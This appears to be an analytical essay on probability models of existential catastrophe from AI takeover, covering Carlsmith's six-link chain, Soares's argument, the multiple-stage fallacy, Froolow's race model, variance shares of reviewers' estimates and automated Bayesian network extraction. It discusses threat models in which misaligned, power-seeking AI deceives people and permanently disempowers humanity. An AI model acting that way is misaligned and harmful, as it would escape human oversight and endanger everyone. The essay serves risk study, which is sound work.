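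*Universal Doomsday* (2013) applies the reverse calculation to existential threats in general, multiplying chances of survival instead of chances of disaster. It assumes N independent threats and treats every survival rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely for each. The chance of surviving all of them is then 2⁻ᴺ, or 1 in 64 for six threats, which matches the 1.6% chance of safety in the table. The median chance of survival is lower, at about 0.3%. These assumptions are a starting point to be revised with evidence, and under them the outlook worsens with every threat added to the list.

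Many models mix the two shapes. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), transformative AI has to arrive and then take over, but after that there are two ways to reach doom, because the AI must be both well aligned and corrigible (open to correction) for things to end well. The formula adds the two routes:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

With all four probabilities at 50%, this gives 18.75%. A chain that required all four failures would give 6.25%, and a model in which any one failure was enough would give 93.75%.

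### Soares's case that survival is the narrow target

In July 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the best-known argument for the opposite structure, in which humanity survives only if many things go right. He was responding to people who kept telling him that the catastrophe he expected seemed to require a narrow set of outcomes. He put the chance of ruin from AGI within our lifetimes above 90%.

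His list of what has to go right has three parts. First, the state of the world must allow disaster to be prevented. There has to be a way to do this with an early, alignable AGI, and a leading organisation has to know of it, accept it, and have enough time to carry it out without government interference. Second, researchers must solve the technical problem. They have to notice every lethal difficulty early enough to fix it, and do much of the work before there is an AGI to study. Third, the organisation has to function. Its managers must be able to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones under great time pressure, and its staff must not leak the technology.

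Soares didn't assign probabilities to these conditions or multiply them. He acknowledged that they are correlated, and that success on one can make another unnecessary. For example, an excellent technical solution might make up for a badly run team. He thought the main common cause was humanity's general competence, so however many problems he lists, his estimate of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about that competence.

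Suppose, as an invented example, that humanity survives only if it meets all 16 conditions. There is a 10% chance that humanity is competent and meets each condition with 98% probability, and a 90% chance that it is not and meets each with 60% probability. The chance of survival is about 7.3%, nearly all of it from the competent case. Taking the weighted average of the two probabilities for each condition before multiplying would give less than 0.1%. Ignoring the shared cause therefore makes the risk look too high in this model, whereas in a chain of failures it would make the risk look too low.

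Readers objected that the list leaves out the important premise that an early misaligned AGI would defeat humanity if it tried. Soares's side considered this very likely, reasoning that human intelligence is very limited compared with what is possible. Another reader thought Soares had neglected the chance that an early accident would provoke a huge effort to prevent a worse one.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

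Yudkowsky makes the standard objection to long chains in *the multiple stage fallacy*. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By the time Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets put that chance at 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

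Yudkowsky blamed three habits. People don't change their minds enough when they imagine the earlier stages coming true. Someone who saw Trump survive four stages would have learned that their whole picture of the election was wrong, but it is hard to learn this by imagining it. People also overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

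The third habit can cause large errors on its own. If six links should each be 80%, the right answer is 26%, but a cautious person who says 60% for each link gets 4.7%.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is still correct, so the objection is about how people choose the probabilities and what they leave out. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimates for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) an egregious example. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. That seems fair, since one surprising election can't show that chains usually give answers that are too low.

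Yudkowsky later applied the label to Carlsmith's 5% estimate, in a comment on the LessWrong post *epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*. He complained that it gave only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Other commenters pointed out that Carlsmith's premise was narrower, covering only whether there would be strong incentives to build APS systems, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. Raising that premise to 100% would increase the total only from 5.1% to 6.4%. One commenter who corrected him still agreed with the broader criticism, because AI could take over even without those incentives.

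A more recent dispute concerns a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, the blogger estimated the risk from misaligned AI in five steps:

| Step, given the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align them | 30% |
| More sophisticated methods fail too | 30% |
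| No near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 40% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

The probabilities of the blogger's five steps multiply to 2.6%. The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and replied that each figure was already conditional on the earlier failures. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that saying so doesn't make it true. He also listed routes that the five steps leave out, such as a single rogue AI among many aligned ones, or people gradually losing influence to AI systems. The steps also leave out deliberate misuse, which the blogger separately put at 8%, about three times the total for misalignment.

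However, middling probabilities can't explain most of this low total. The three middle links are all at 40% or below and multiply to 3.6%. If each were 50%, the total for the whole chain would be 9%. Harms disputes the reasons given for these three estimates at length. Much of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is, and would remain if both sides used the same structure.

*disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, describes the same error in reverse. When any one of several events would be enough on its own, slightly overestimating each can make the total far too high. Harms gives an example that works against his own side. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. Someone who knows nothing about any particular year might give each a 99% chance of survival, which implies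 a 63% chance of death over the century. With 99.9% for each year, the chance of death is only about 10%, and few people could say which figure is right for 2093.

### Muddling through, and a demand for numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has argued that humanity might avoid catastrophe without ever having a good plan. The MTAIR team describes a similar argument against models in which survival requires a long list of successes. According to this argument, humanity has never dealt with a threat by first securing a clear path to permanent safety. The Cold War rivals, for example, avoided nuclear war without one, despite deep hostility. If many combinations of partial measures would be enough, survival doesn't require every success on a list like Soares's.

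Soares thinks AI is different because many groups are trying to build AGI and any one of them could cause the catastrophe. He thinks somebody has to build an aligned AGI and quickly use it to end the danger from all the others. Muddling through is more plausible if progress is gradual and early failures are survivable. So the choice of structure depends partly on the same disagreements about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment that affect the probabilities in Carlsmith's chain.

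The PIBBSS fellows who reviewed the MTAIR model thought Carlsmith's chain leaned towards optimism, but they didn't want to replace it with a model that leaned towards pessimism. The MTAIR team likewise concluded that people should be uncertain about which structure is right.

Froolow was less sympathetic to the complaint that conjunctive models are biased, and argued that critics who think catastrophe has many independent causes should publish a model that shows this. On this view, "bias" is the wrong word, because a conjunctive model may accurately describe a world that isn't ours. Froolow was surprised that AI researchers felt so little pressure to draw their models.

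Jenner, a reader of Froolow's first essay, suspected that the lack of published alternatives was a source of bias. People who believe in many routes to catastrophe may be less inclined to write down a list of probabilities and multiply them, so a search for numerical models will mostly find chains. Jenner expected the same kind of survey to produce a much higher risk estimate with a model like Soares's, but thought that estimate would probably be too high.

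### Froolow's race

Froolow, who builds models in health economics, entered a second essay in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest to show how much one structural assumption could matter. Carlsmith's chain gives the probability that AI passes every step on the way to catastrophe. It doesn't track when the steps happen, so it can't represent a solution to alignment that arrives after AGI but before the catastrophe.

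Froolow compared the chain to a hurdles race with one runner. If the runner clears every hurdle, humanity loses. The new model adds two competitors and asks who finishes first:

- **Out-of-control AI** has to pass the same steps as in the chain, and each step takes time.
- **Alignment** finishes when somebody finds a solution so complete that the risk from out-of-control AI drops to zero.
- **Unrelated catastrophe** covers disasters such as a pandemic, an asteroid impact or a permanent totalitarian government. It also includes people deliberately using AI to cause a catastrophe.

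The simulation assumes that people invent AGI by 2070. Each run draws the times at random from the answers to Froolow's 2022 survey, but the probability of passing each step stays fixed at the survey's average. Froolow fixed these probabilities so that nobody could attribute the result to the first essay's sampling method. The rates for natural disasters and totalitarianism come from published estimates.

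Without the race, the risk of an out-of-control catastrophe was 9.8%. With it, the risk was 6.7%.

The fall happens because uncertain dates can change the order of events. The respondents' median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Froolow asked, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. A model that used only the medians would always put the solution three to six years after the catastrophe. But about 20% of the responses put alignment strictly before catastrophe, and among people who thought alignment was possible within a century, that share was 65%.

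Suppose, as an invented example of the same effect, that a catastrophe is equally likely to be due in 2040, 2055 or 2080, and a solution is equally likely to arrive in 2045, 2060 or 2090. The solution comes first in three of the nine possible pairs: 2045 before 2055, 2045 before 2080, and 2060 before 2080. It therefore prevents a third of the catastrophes, which would reduce a risk of 9.8% to 6.5%. Comparing only the medians would suggest that the solution never arrives in time, because 2060 is later than 2055.

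This is a real change in the mean, unlike the fall in Froolow's first essay. Uncertainty about the dates doesn't average out, because a solution that arrives one year early prevents the catastrophe and one that arrives one year late does nothing.

Not all of the 3.1 percentage points represent extra safety. Froolow noted that much of the probability moved to other disasters, which can happen before AI causes one. The draws may also overstate how often alignment is solved before a catastrophe. If they mix dates from different people, they can pair one person's late catastrophe with another's early solution. Keeping each person's dates together would put alignment first in about 20% of cases, which by itself would lower the estimate from 9.8% to only about 7.8%.

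### What moves the race result

Froolow tested two extreme dates for the invention of AGI, 2024 and 2070. The later date roughly halved the risk of an out-of-control catastrophe, because researchers had longer to find a solution. Each year of delay raised the chance of a good outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, though Froolow doubted that the model was good enough to support that figure. If the catastrophe comes soon, there is little time for a competing outcome to happen first, and the estimate moves back towards the chain's 9.8%.

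The assumption about alignment matters more. In the main model, researchers solve alignment in a single step, and from then on nobody can lose control of an AI. Froolow admitted that this is probably unrealistic. The model may underestimate the benefit of alignment, because a partial solution might prevent some catastrophes years before a complete one arrives. It may also overestimate the benefit, because a careless developer might not use a complete solution.

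Froolow tried a version of the model in which researchers could also succeed by developing a reliable test for misalignment before anyone gave AI access to high-risk inputs. Governments could then ban unsafe systems while they still had the power to do so. This change lowered the estimated risk substantially, and Froolow guessed that a convincing model of alignment in several steps might halve it again. This version was exploratory, and Froolow was reluctant to present it alongside the main results.

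The model makes other simplifications. It counts respondents who gave no date for alignment as believing that alignment is impossible, although some may just have skipped the question. It assumes that researchers need time most, when they might need money or expertise more. It also doesn't allow for governments spending more on safety as the danger grows.

Adding the race to the model may double-count the chance that researchers solve alignment in time. Froolow tried to avoid this by using the original alignment link only for the chance that alignment is trivially easy, and the race for the chance that it is hard but possible. But the survey questions didn't separate these two cases, so respondents estimating whether a dangerous AGI would disempower humanity may already have allowed for researchers finding a solution in time. If so, 6.7% is too low.

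Froolow pointed out that a non-expert had changed the answer by a third with one adjustment. That supports examining the model's structure more closely, even if the adjusted figure is unreliable. Froolow didn't claim to have built a better model than Carlsmith's, since a simpler model leaves out details that a complicated one can get wrong.

### Averaging over several structures

Jenner suggested that researchers include this kind of doubt by writing down several models, asking people how much weight each deserves, running the calculation for each one and averaging the results using those weights. If the models exclude one another and the weights add up to 100%, this is the law of total probability again, with models in place of possible worlds.

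A chain like Carlsmith's might give a mean risk of 5%, and a rival model like Soares's might give 90%. These figures are only illustrations, because Carlsmith and Soares were not answering exactly the same question.

| Weight on the chain | Weight on the rival | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5% |
| 95% | 5% | 9.3% |
| 90% | 10% | 13.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% | 47.5% |

Moving ten percentage points of weight from the chain to the rival model adds 8.5 points to the estimated risk. With 80% of the weight on the chain and 20% on the rival, doubling the chain's estimate from 5% to 10% would add only 4 points. Someone with even modest doubts about the chain's structure could therefore learn more by examining those doubts than by refining the estimates for its six links.

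A simulation can keep the whole distribution if each run first picks a model at random according to the weights and then draws that model's links. The median can be very misleading here. Suppose the two models are the six-link example and its mirror image, with weights of 80% and 20%. The mean risk rises from 1.6% to 20.9%, while the median stays at 0.07%, because more than half of all runs still produce a low risk.

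Averaging is right only when the models are competing accounts of the same outcome. If they describe different routes to catastrophe, and both routes exist, their probabilities have to be combined instead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) splits existential risk from AI into outcomes that follow a specified large catastrophe and outcomes that don't, such as gradual and permanent disempowerment, and adds the two probabilities. The paper gives no estimates of its own, but if the first were 5% and the second 4%, the total would be 9%, whereas averaging them would give 4.5%.

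Few people have published weights for competing model structures, largely because few complete models exist. Soares's list has no probabilities, and turning it into a model would require estimating how each condition depends on all the others. The MTAIR team wanted to compare a conjunctive and a disjunctive model in detail, and suggested a shorter version of Carlsmith's chain as another candidate. In 2023, though, it had numbers only for the original chain. Existing models also use different deadlines and definitions of catastrophe, so researchers would have to adjust them to a common deadline and definition before averaging them.

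Even then, the weights would be hard to justify. Forecasters can weight rival election models by their past accuracy, but no model of AI takeover has such a record. Jenner, who proposed the survey of weights, was "still not a big fan" of the approach, but preferred it to giving one structure all the weight by default.

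## Which link produces most of the spread?

The disempowerment link is the strongest candidate, but the evidence is weak. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, it contributes most when the spread is measured in percentage points. On a logarithmic scale, alignment difficulty contributes most, mainly because one reviewer gave it a probability of 0.1%. Froolow also singled out disempowerment when analysing the 2022 survey, but named alignment difficulty in the essay's conclusion.

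### Two ways to divide the spread

A link's variance share is the part of the output's variance (the square of its standard deviation) that comes from uncertainty about that link. There are two natural ways to divide the variance among independent links.

The first uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so the share of link i is

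Var(ln pᵢ) / [Var(ln p₁) + Var(ln p₂) + … + Var(ln p₆)]

and the six shares add up to 100%.

The second uses the probabilities themselves. Let cᵢ again be a link's standard deviation divided by its mean. If someone learned the value of link i and nothing else, their estimate for the whole chain would move in proportion to that value. The variance of this movement is cᵢ² times the square of the mean product. The variance of the whole product, from the earlier formula for spread, is (1 + c₁²) × … × (1 + c₆²) − 1 times the same square. Dividing one by the other gives the first-order share:

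cᵢ² / [(1 + c₁²) × (1 + c₂²) × … × (1 + c₆²) − 1]

First-order shares add up to less than 100%. The rest of the variance comes from combinations of links, since a high value for one link raises the product more when the others are high too.

Statisticians call these shares first-order Sobol' indices. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) also defines a total index, which adds the shares from every combination that includes the link. Total indices can sum to more than 100%, because each combination counts once for every link in it. According to *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024), the first-order index identifies the input whose value, if known, would reduce the uncertainty most. The total index identifies inputs that a modeller can safely fix at a single number.

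Some recent models of AI progress use this method. In each run, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws random values for six inputs and checks whether an intelligence explosion occurs. If one occurs in a proportion p of the runs, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p). An input's first-order share is the fraction of that variance we would expect to remove by learning the input's exact value.

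The two scales can rank links in opposite orders, as in this invented chain of two links:

| Link | Share on the log scale | First-order share on the raw scale |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be 20% or 80% | 10% | 70% |
| 90% chance of being 50%, 10% chance of being 0.05% | 90% | 22% |

The rare value of 0.05% accounts for most of the spread on the log scale, because every division by ten counts the same there. On the raw scale, it can only bring the product down to about zero, and a value of 1% would do nearly the same. The raw scale is better for estimating the overall probability of catastrophe, which is the mean of the products, while the log scale is better for measuring how many powers of ten the simulated answers span.

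### What the reviewers answered

Carlsmith's post *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects the published reviews of his report and includes a table of the probabilities. Nine of the twelve reviewers gave an exact figure for every link, and David Wallace gave exact figures for every link except catastrophe.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failure | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
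|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
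| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| **Mean of the first nine** | **62%** | **67%** | **52%** | **58%** | **53%** | **84%** | |

The other two reviewers' estimates don't fit the table. Soares merged several links and put the overall probability above 77%. An anonymous computer scientist mostly gave upper or lower bounds, including "far below 1%" for disempowerment.

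The reviewers gave different reasons for their views on disempowerment. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily unless AI improved very suddenly or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. He expected rival AI systems, good cybersecurity and control over computing power to help. Daniel Kokotajlo thought a civilisation that had already failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage would probably fail again. Thorstad doubted that any loss of power would be permanent.

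Some reviewers didn't fully trust the totals that their own answers implied. Ben Garfinkel wrote in the comments on the *Reviews* post that his total of 0.4% surprised him a little, since he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. He thought the long chain might have biased his answer downwards. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but he put the total at 65%, partly because he worried about the multiple-stage fallacy.

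### Both rankings

The shares below are a calculation from the nine complete sets of answers, not results published by Carlsmith, Froolow or the MTAIR team. The calculation treats each reviewer's answer to a link as equally likely and assumes the links are independent. Some columns don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Link | Log scale, all nine | Log scale, without Thorstad | Raw scale, all nine | Raw scale, without Thorstad |
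|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 2% | 15% | 7% | 14% |
| Incentives | 3% | 4% | 7% | 5% |
| Alignment difficulty | **56%** | 22% | 17% | 14% |
| High-impact failure | 6% | **36%** | 13% | 19% |
| Disempowerment | 32% | 21% | **21%** | **20%** |
| Catastrophe | 1% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Combinations of links | – | – | 33% | 24% |

On the log scale, alignment difficulty produces the most spread because of Thorstad's answer of 0.1%, which accounts for 84% of that link's log variance. If that answer were 1%, disempowerment would produce the most, with 47% of the spread against 36% for alignment difficulty. On the raw scale, the same change makes almost no difference, and alignment difficulty still produces 17% of the spread.

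The log ranking is still unreliable with Thorstad removed. High-impact failure moves into first place, but only because the anonymous software engineer gave it 10%. That reviewer was optimistic that early accidents would teach people to prevent larger ones. Removing that reviewer too cuts the link's share from 36% to 9% and returns alignment difficulty to first place.

The raw ranking is steadier, but disempowerment's lead is small. Without Thorstad, disempowerment is less than one percentage point ahead of high-impact failure. Adding Wallace's five answers would then put timelines first on both scales, because he gave that link 10%. The reviewers' answers better support the weaker conclusion that incentives and catastrophe contribute little, and that the three links from alignment difficulty to disempowerment contribute most of the spread that can be assigned to single links.

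Readers of the reviews disagreed about whether to take Thorstad's figures seriously. One suggested that he practise calibration, which means training to make stated probabilities match how often things happen. Another replied that nothing is wrong in principle with extreme probabilities, because someone who spreads 100% over millions of possibilities must give most of them tiny probabilities. But this reader also found some of the numbers in the table "pretty ridiculous".

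A third reader argued for more caution about very low probabilities than about very high ones. Giving a link 100% has the same effect as leaving it out, which nobody would find extreme, whereas giving it 0.1% divides the total by a thousand. This is a reason to examine the arguments for a very low answer closely, but not to discard it automatically, since the link does determine the result if Thorstad is right about alignment difficulty.

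### A check with the superforecasters

The superforecasters recruited by Good Judgment provide a second set of answers. Before they compared notes, 20 of the 21 gave a number for every link. The same calculation on the raw scale gives these first-order shares:

| Link | Mean answer | First-order share |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 61% | 3% |
| Incentives | 79% | 1% |
| Alignment difficulty | 51% | 4% |
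| High-impact failure | 33% | 9% |
| Disempowerment | 18% | **14%** |
| Catastrophe | 61% | 5% |
| Combinations of links | | 63% |

Disempowerment again ranks first, with answers from 0% to 70%. Its total index is 59%, so more than half of the variance involves this link. But learning its value alone would remove only about a seventh of the variance on average, because the superforecasters also disagreed widely about the other links. The links can't be ranked on a log scale here because the logarithm of the 0% answer is minus infinity.

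The catastrophe link contributes more to the spread among the superforecasters than among Carlsmith's reviewers. Several superforecasters gave it 20% or less, while others gave it 95% or more. This disagreement is partly about values, so evidence about AI systems may not settle it.

All of these shares depend on two assumptions. The first is that the links are independent, which isn't true of the reviewers' estimates. Multiplying each reviewer's estimates together and averaging the nine products gives about 11%, twice the 5.6% that comes from drawing each link separately. When links are correlated, knowing one gives information about the others, so some of the spread can't be attributed to any single link. Shapley effects, the subject of the 2018 paper, are a way to divide this shared part among the links.

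A link's share of the spread also depends partly on how much of the argument the author put into it. If Carlsmith had combined high-impact failure and disempowerment into a single link, that link would account for 56% of the variance on the log scale, without Thorstad and still with independent draws.

### Froolow's low-risk and high-risk worlds

Froolow compared the answers behind "safe" synthetic estimates (below 3%) with those behind "dangerous" ones (above 35%), rather than calculating variance shares. A link is informative by this measure if its answers differ greatly between the two groups.

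The safe and dangerous estimates had almost the same answers for incentives. For alignment difficulty, many safe estimates contained low answers and almost no dangerous ones did, so confidence that this link is at or below 20% would be good evidence of a safe world. Froolow found two other links more informative. One was disempowerment, where the useful question was whether its probability is below about 50%. The other was whether people would deliberately give an AI a catastrophic task, which Froolow set aside because such a task could kill most people without counting as a loss of control. That left disempowerment as the link most worth studying.

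Part of this pattern is unavoidable because a product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor. An estimate above 35% therefore requires all six answers to be above 35%. The links differ in how often people give an answer of 35% or less. Of the nine reviewers, three did so for disempowerment, two for each of timelines, alignment difficulty and high-impact failure, one for incentives, and none for catastrophe.

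Froolow also warned against reading the comparison too directly, because safe estimates were much more common than dangerous ones. An answer that appears at the same rate in both groups still comes from a safe estimate most of the time.

The essay is inconsistent about which link produces most of the spread. In the summary, Froolow calls the chance of stopping an AI with substantial resources "the best early differentiator" between low-risk and high-risk worlds. In the conclusion, Froolow uses the same phrase for the chance that alignment is easy. The analysis supports the summary, and so does the advice to funders, where Froolow writes that a 60% chance of containing such an AI would make a safe world very likely. The conclusion doesn't explain the change, so it may be a mistake.

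Two of the survey results described earlier also suggest that disempowerment produces most of the spread. The self-described experts put its probability at about 3 in 4 and the other respondents at about 1 in 2, which explains more than half of the gap between the experts' total and the full group's. Disempowerment was also the only link that kept a tenfold spread after Froolow discarded the most extreme answers. Its spread therefore doesn't depend only on a few unusual respondents, unlike the spread of alignment difficulty among Carlsmith's reviewers.

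### The curves in the 2023 model

The MTAIR team published a graph of the six curves it fitted to the reviewers' answers. The timelines curve is spread almost evenly from 0% to 100%. The catastrophe curve sits near 100%, so multiplying by that link can change the product only slightly.

An even spread from 0% to 100% has a mean of 50% and a c² of one third. Disempowerment has almost exactly the same c² in the nine reviewers' raw answers, three times that of timelines. So a modeller who draws from the fitted curves will find timelines more important than a modeller who draws from the raw answers will.

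The curve for alignment difficulty is still wider than the one for timelines, because Thorstad's answer stretches it even further. The article doesn't break down the final variance by link, so it doesn't rank the links by how much spread they produce.

No later work seems to have produced a better ranking. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) suggests looking for the most influential assumptions once there are models of particular routes to catastrophe that are supported by data, but it doesn't rank the assumptions itself.

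### What has changed by late 2026

The reviewers answered the timelines question in 2021 and 2022, and events since then have affected this link most directly. It requires only that APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070.

In the comments on the *Reviews* post, Kokotajlo and Carlsmith discussed how much more computing power APS systems would need than the largest systems of 2020 used. Carlsmith gave a 25% chance that a million times more would be enough and a 65% chance that a trillion times more would be. His figures implied about a 20% chance of APS systems by 2030, compared with Kokotajlo's 50%. Kokotajlo thought this difference hardly mattered for decisions, but Carlsmith thought it could, especially if takeover is more likely when AI arrives soon.

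Whether today's AI agents already qualify depends on the three parts of Carlsmith's definition.

The reviewers disagreed about what "agentic planning" means. Garfinkel's example was the Go-playing program AlphaGo. One version simulates possible moves before choosing, which he counted as planning. A version that picks its move in one pass through a neural network doesn't plan in his strict sense, because extra time can't improve its choice. Kokotajlo thought a large enough network might learn to run something like those simulations internally. Current reasoning models meet Garfinkel's stricter test, because they can often improve an answer by working on it longer, without further training.

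To meet the advanced capability criterion, an APS system must outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power. Researchers often track progress with the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the horizon's growth rate as one of its six inputs and cites a 2025 finding that the horizon doubles equally quickly for success rates of 50% and 80%. Agents now carry out long software tasks with little supervision, which is strong evidence of progress in one powerful domain but weaker evidence about political strategy or persuasion, where success is harder to measure.

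Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness concerns the understanding that a system uses when it makes plans. Current models can explain what an AI would gain from having power over people, but this doesn't show that they use that understanding when they plan.

Existing agents therefore meet the planning part of the APS definition and at least some of the capability part, but the evidence on strategic awareness is less direct. Even if none of them is an APS system yet, developers have more than four decades left before the deadline. Carlsmith's 65% now looks too low, and a figure near 100% is easier to defend.

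Setting the timelines link to 90% raises Carlsmith's product from 5.1% to 7.1%, and setting it to 100% raises it to 7.9%. At 100%, the link also stops contributing variance, so among the nine reviewers, disempowerment's first-order share of the variance rises from 21% to 25%, and alignment difficulty's rises from 17% to 20%.

The change has a much larger effect on people who expected APS systems to take a long time:

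| Reviewer | Product with original timelines | Product with timelines at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace (five links) | 1.7% | 17.1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 57% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |

Settling one link can widen the final distribution. With the nine reviewers' answers and independent draws, fixing one link at a high value raises the mean from 5.6% to 9.0% and the standard deviation from 7.0 to 10.4 percentage points. The spread shrinks relative to the mean but grows in absolute terms, because the other five links now multiply a larger number. A link's first-order share is an average over all the values the link might turn out to have, so the variance can still increase if the link is at the top of its range.

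These products keep the other five answers fixed, so they aren't new forecasts. In principle, each of those answers already assumes that APS systems arrive, but it may also assume something about how they arrive. Wallace suspected that people would have to understand an AI's goals fairly well before they could build an APS system, and he doubted that developers would instil goals with anything as crude as training data. If today's training methods produced APS systems, that would undermine part of his reason for giving alignment difficulty only 30%. An early arrival would also leave less time for safety research and more time before 2070 for something to go wrong.

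Agreement about timelines might not bring people concerned about AI risk and sceptics much closer. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for the questions whose answers would most change each group's minds. Progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong candidate for changing either group's views. The most important questions for the concerned group tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while those for the sceptics tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. In Carlsmith's chain, the concerned group would therefore learn most about alignment difficulty, and the sceptics about high-impact failure and disempowerment.

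## Where can the structure and the numbers come from?

Most of the models described so far took their structure from Carlsmith and their numbers from a few dozen reviewers, forecasters and volunteers. Several groups have looked for better sources. The MTAIR team planned to find out how experts think about AI risk before asking them for probabilities. Meyer used language models to extract both the structure and the numbers from written arguments. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, combined the judgements of expert panels with AI systems' scores on standard tests. None of this work has produced a new estimate of the probability of takeover, and SaferAI's finished models cover cyber attacks by people using AI.

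### When experts disagree about the diagram

Expert elicitation means collecting probabilities from specialists by a set procedure. It is fairly simple when the specialists agree on how a system works. The modeller draws a graph, asks them whether it is right, and collects a distribution from each specialist for every node. The modeller can then average the distributions for each node and run a Monte Carlo simulation.

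The MTAIR team thought this wouldn't be enough for AI risk, because experts disagree about the graph as well as the numbers. Some expect AI to be aligned by default, while others think almost no possible AI would be. Someone in the first group may have no considered answer to a question that assumes alignment has failed. Experts also use terms such as "mesa-optimiser" in different ways, so two people who assign 30% to the same node may be answering different questions.

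Averaging experts' estimates can remove a connection that every expert believes in. Suppose one expert expects early AI accidents to make people more careful, and puts the chance of a later catastrophe at 10% after an accident and 50% without one. Another sees accidents as a sign that AI is dangerous, and puts the chance at 50% after an accident and 10% without one. Both averages are 30%, which implies that accidents make no difference. To avoid this, a modeller has to keep the two experts' models separate and average only their final answers.

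The team proposed starting with concepts and leaving the numbers for later. It adapted pile sorting, a method from sociology and anthropology. A participant sorts cards with AI safety terms into groups, adding missing terms or copying a card that belongs in several groups. Meanwhile, an interviewer asks what the terms mean, why some of them belong together and whether other experts would agree. Comparing the results should show where participants understand the subject differently.

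Experts' answers about numbers can also change the graph. An expert might say that their forecast for computer hardware depends on whether AI has already sped up economic growth. The modeller would then add an arrow from growth to hardware and ask for two distributions instead of one.

When the team described this plan, it had tried pile sorting only on its own members and hadn't worked out how to summarise the results. It also had no simple rule for choosing experts. The people who understand mesa-optimisers best are mostly those who already worry about them, so asking only them would bias the answer. General forecasters may give more accurate probabilities, and the team hoped to combine the two groups. The team also thought the map of disagreements might be more useful than any numbers.

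### Extracting a network from a written argument

Meyer estimates that building each of the MTAIR project's models by hand took 200 to 400 hours of expert time. Meyer wrote a program, AMTAIR (Automating Transformative AI Risk Modeling), to do this work faster, and it was the subject of a master's thesis in May 2025.

The program works in two stages. First, a language model reads a text and produces an argument map, a structured outline of the claims and how they connect. Here the connections show what causes what, whereas in an ordinary argument map they show which claims support or oppose others. A person can then check the map. In the second stage, the program lists every probability the map needs, and a language model fills them in. The model uses the author's figures where there are any and otherwise translates words into numbers, so "very likely" might become 85%.

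The result is a Bayesian network like the one Pilditch built by hand. Modellers call the list of probabilities for each proposition its conditional probability table. Meyer's test case is a lawn that rain or a sprinkler can make wet:

| Rain | Sprinkler | Chance that the grass is wet |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | 99% |
| No | On | 90% |
| Yes | Off | 80% |
| No | Off | 1% |

It rains 20% of the time, and the sprinkler is on 1% of the time when it rains and 40% of the time when it doesn't. These figures imply that the sprinkler is on about 32% of the time and the grass is wet about 45% of the time. Meyer's printed results swap these two totals.

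From Carlsmith's report, the program extracted 23 propositions and 29 arrows, and generated more than 100 questions about probabilities. Carlsmith's chain has only six probabilities, so the language model had to infer many of the others. For example, the network gives these chances that developers deploy an AI that may be misaligned:

| Incentives to build APS systems | AI deceives people | Chance of deployment |
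|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | 90% |
| Strong | No | 75% |
| Weak | Yes | 60% |
| Weak | No | 30% |

The figures are plausible, but none of them is among Carlsmith's six.

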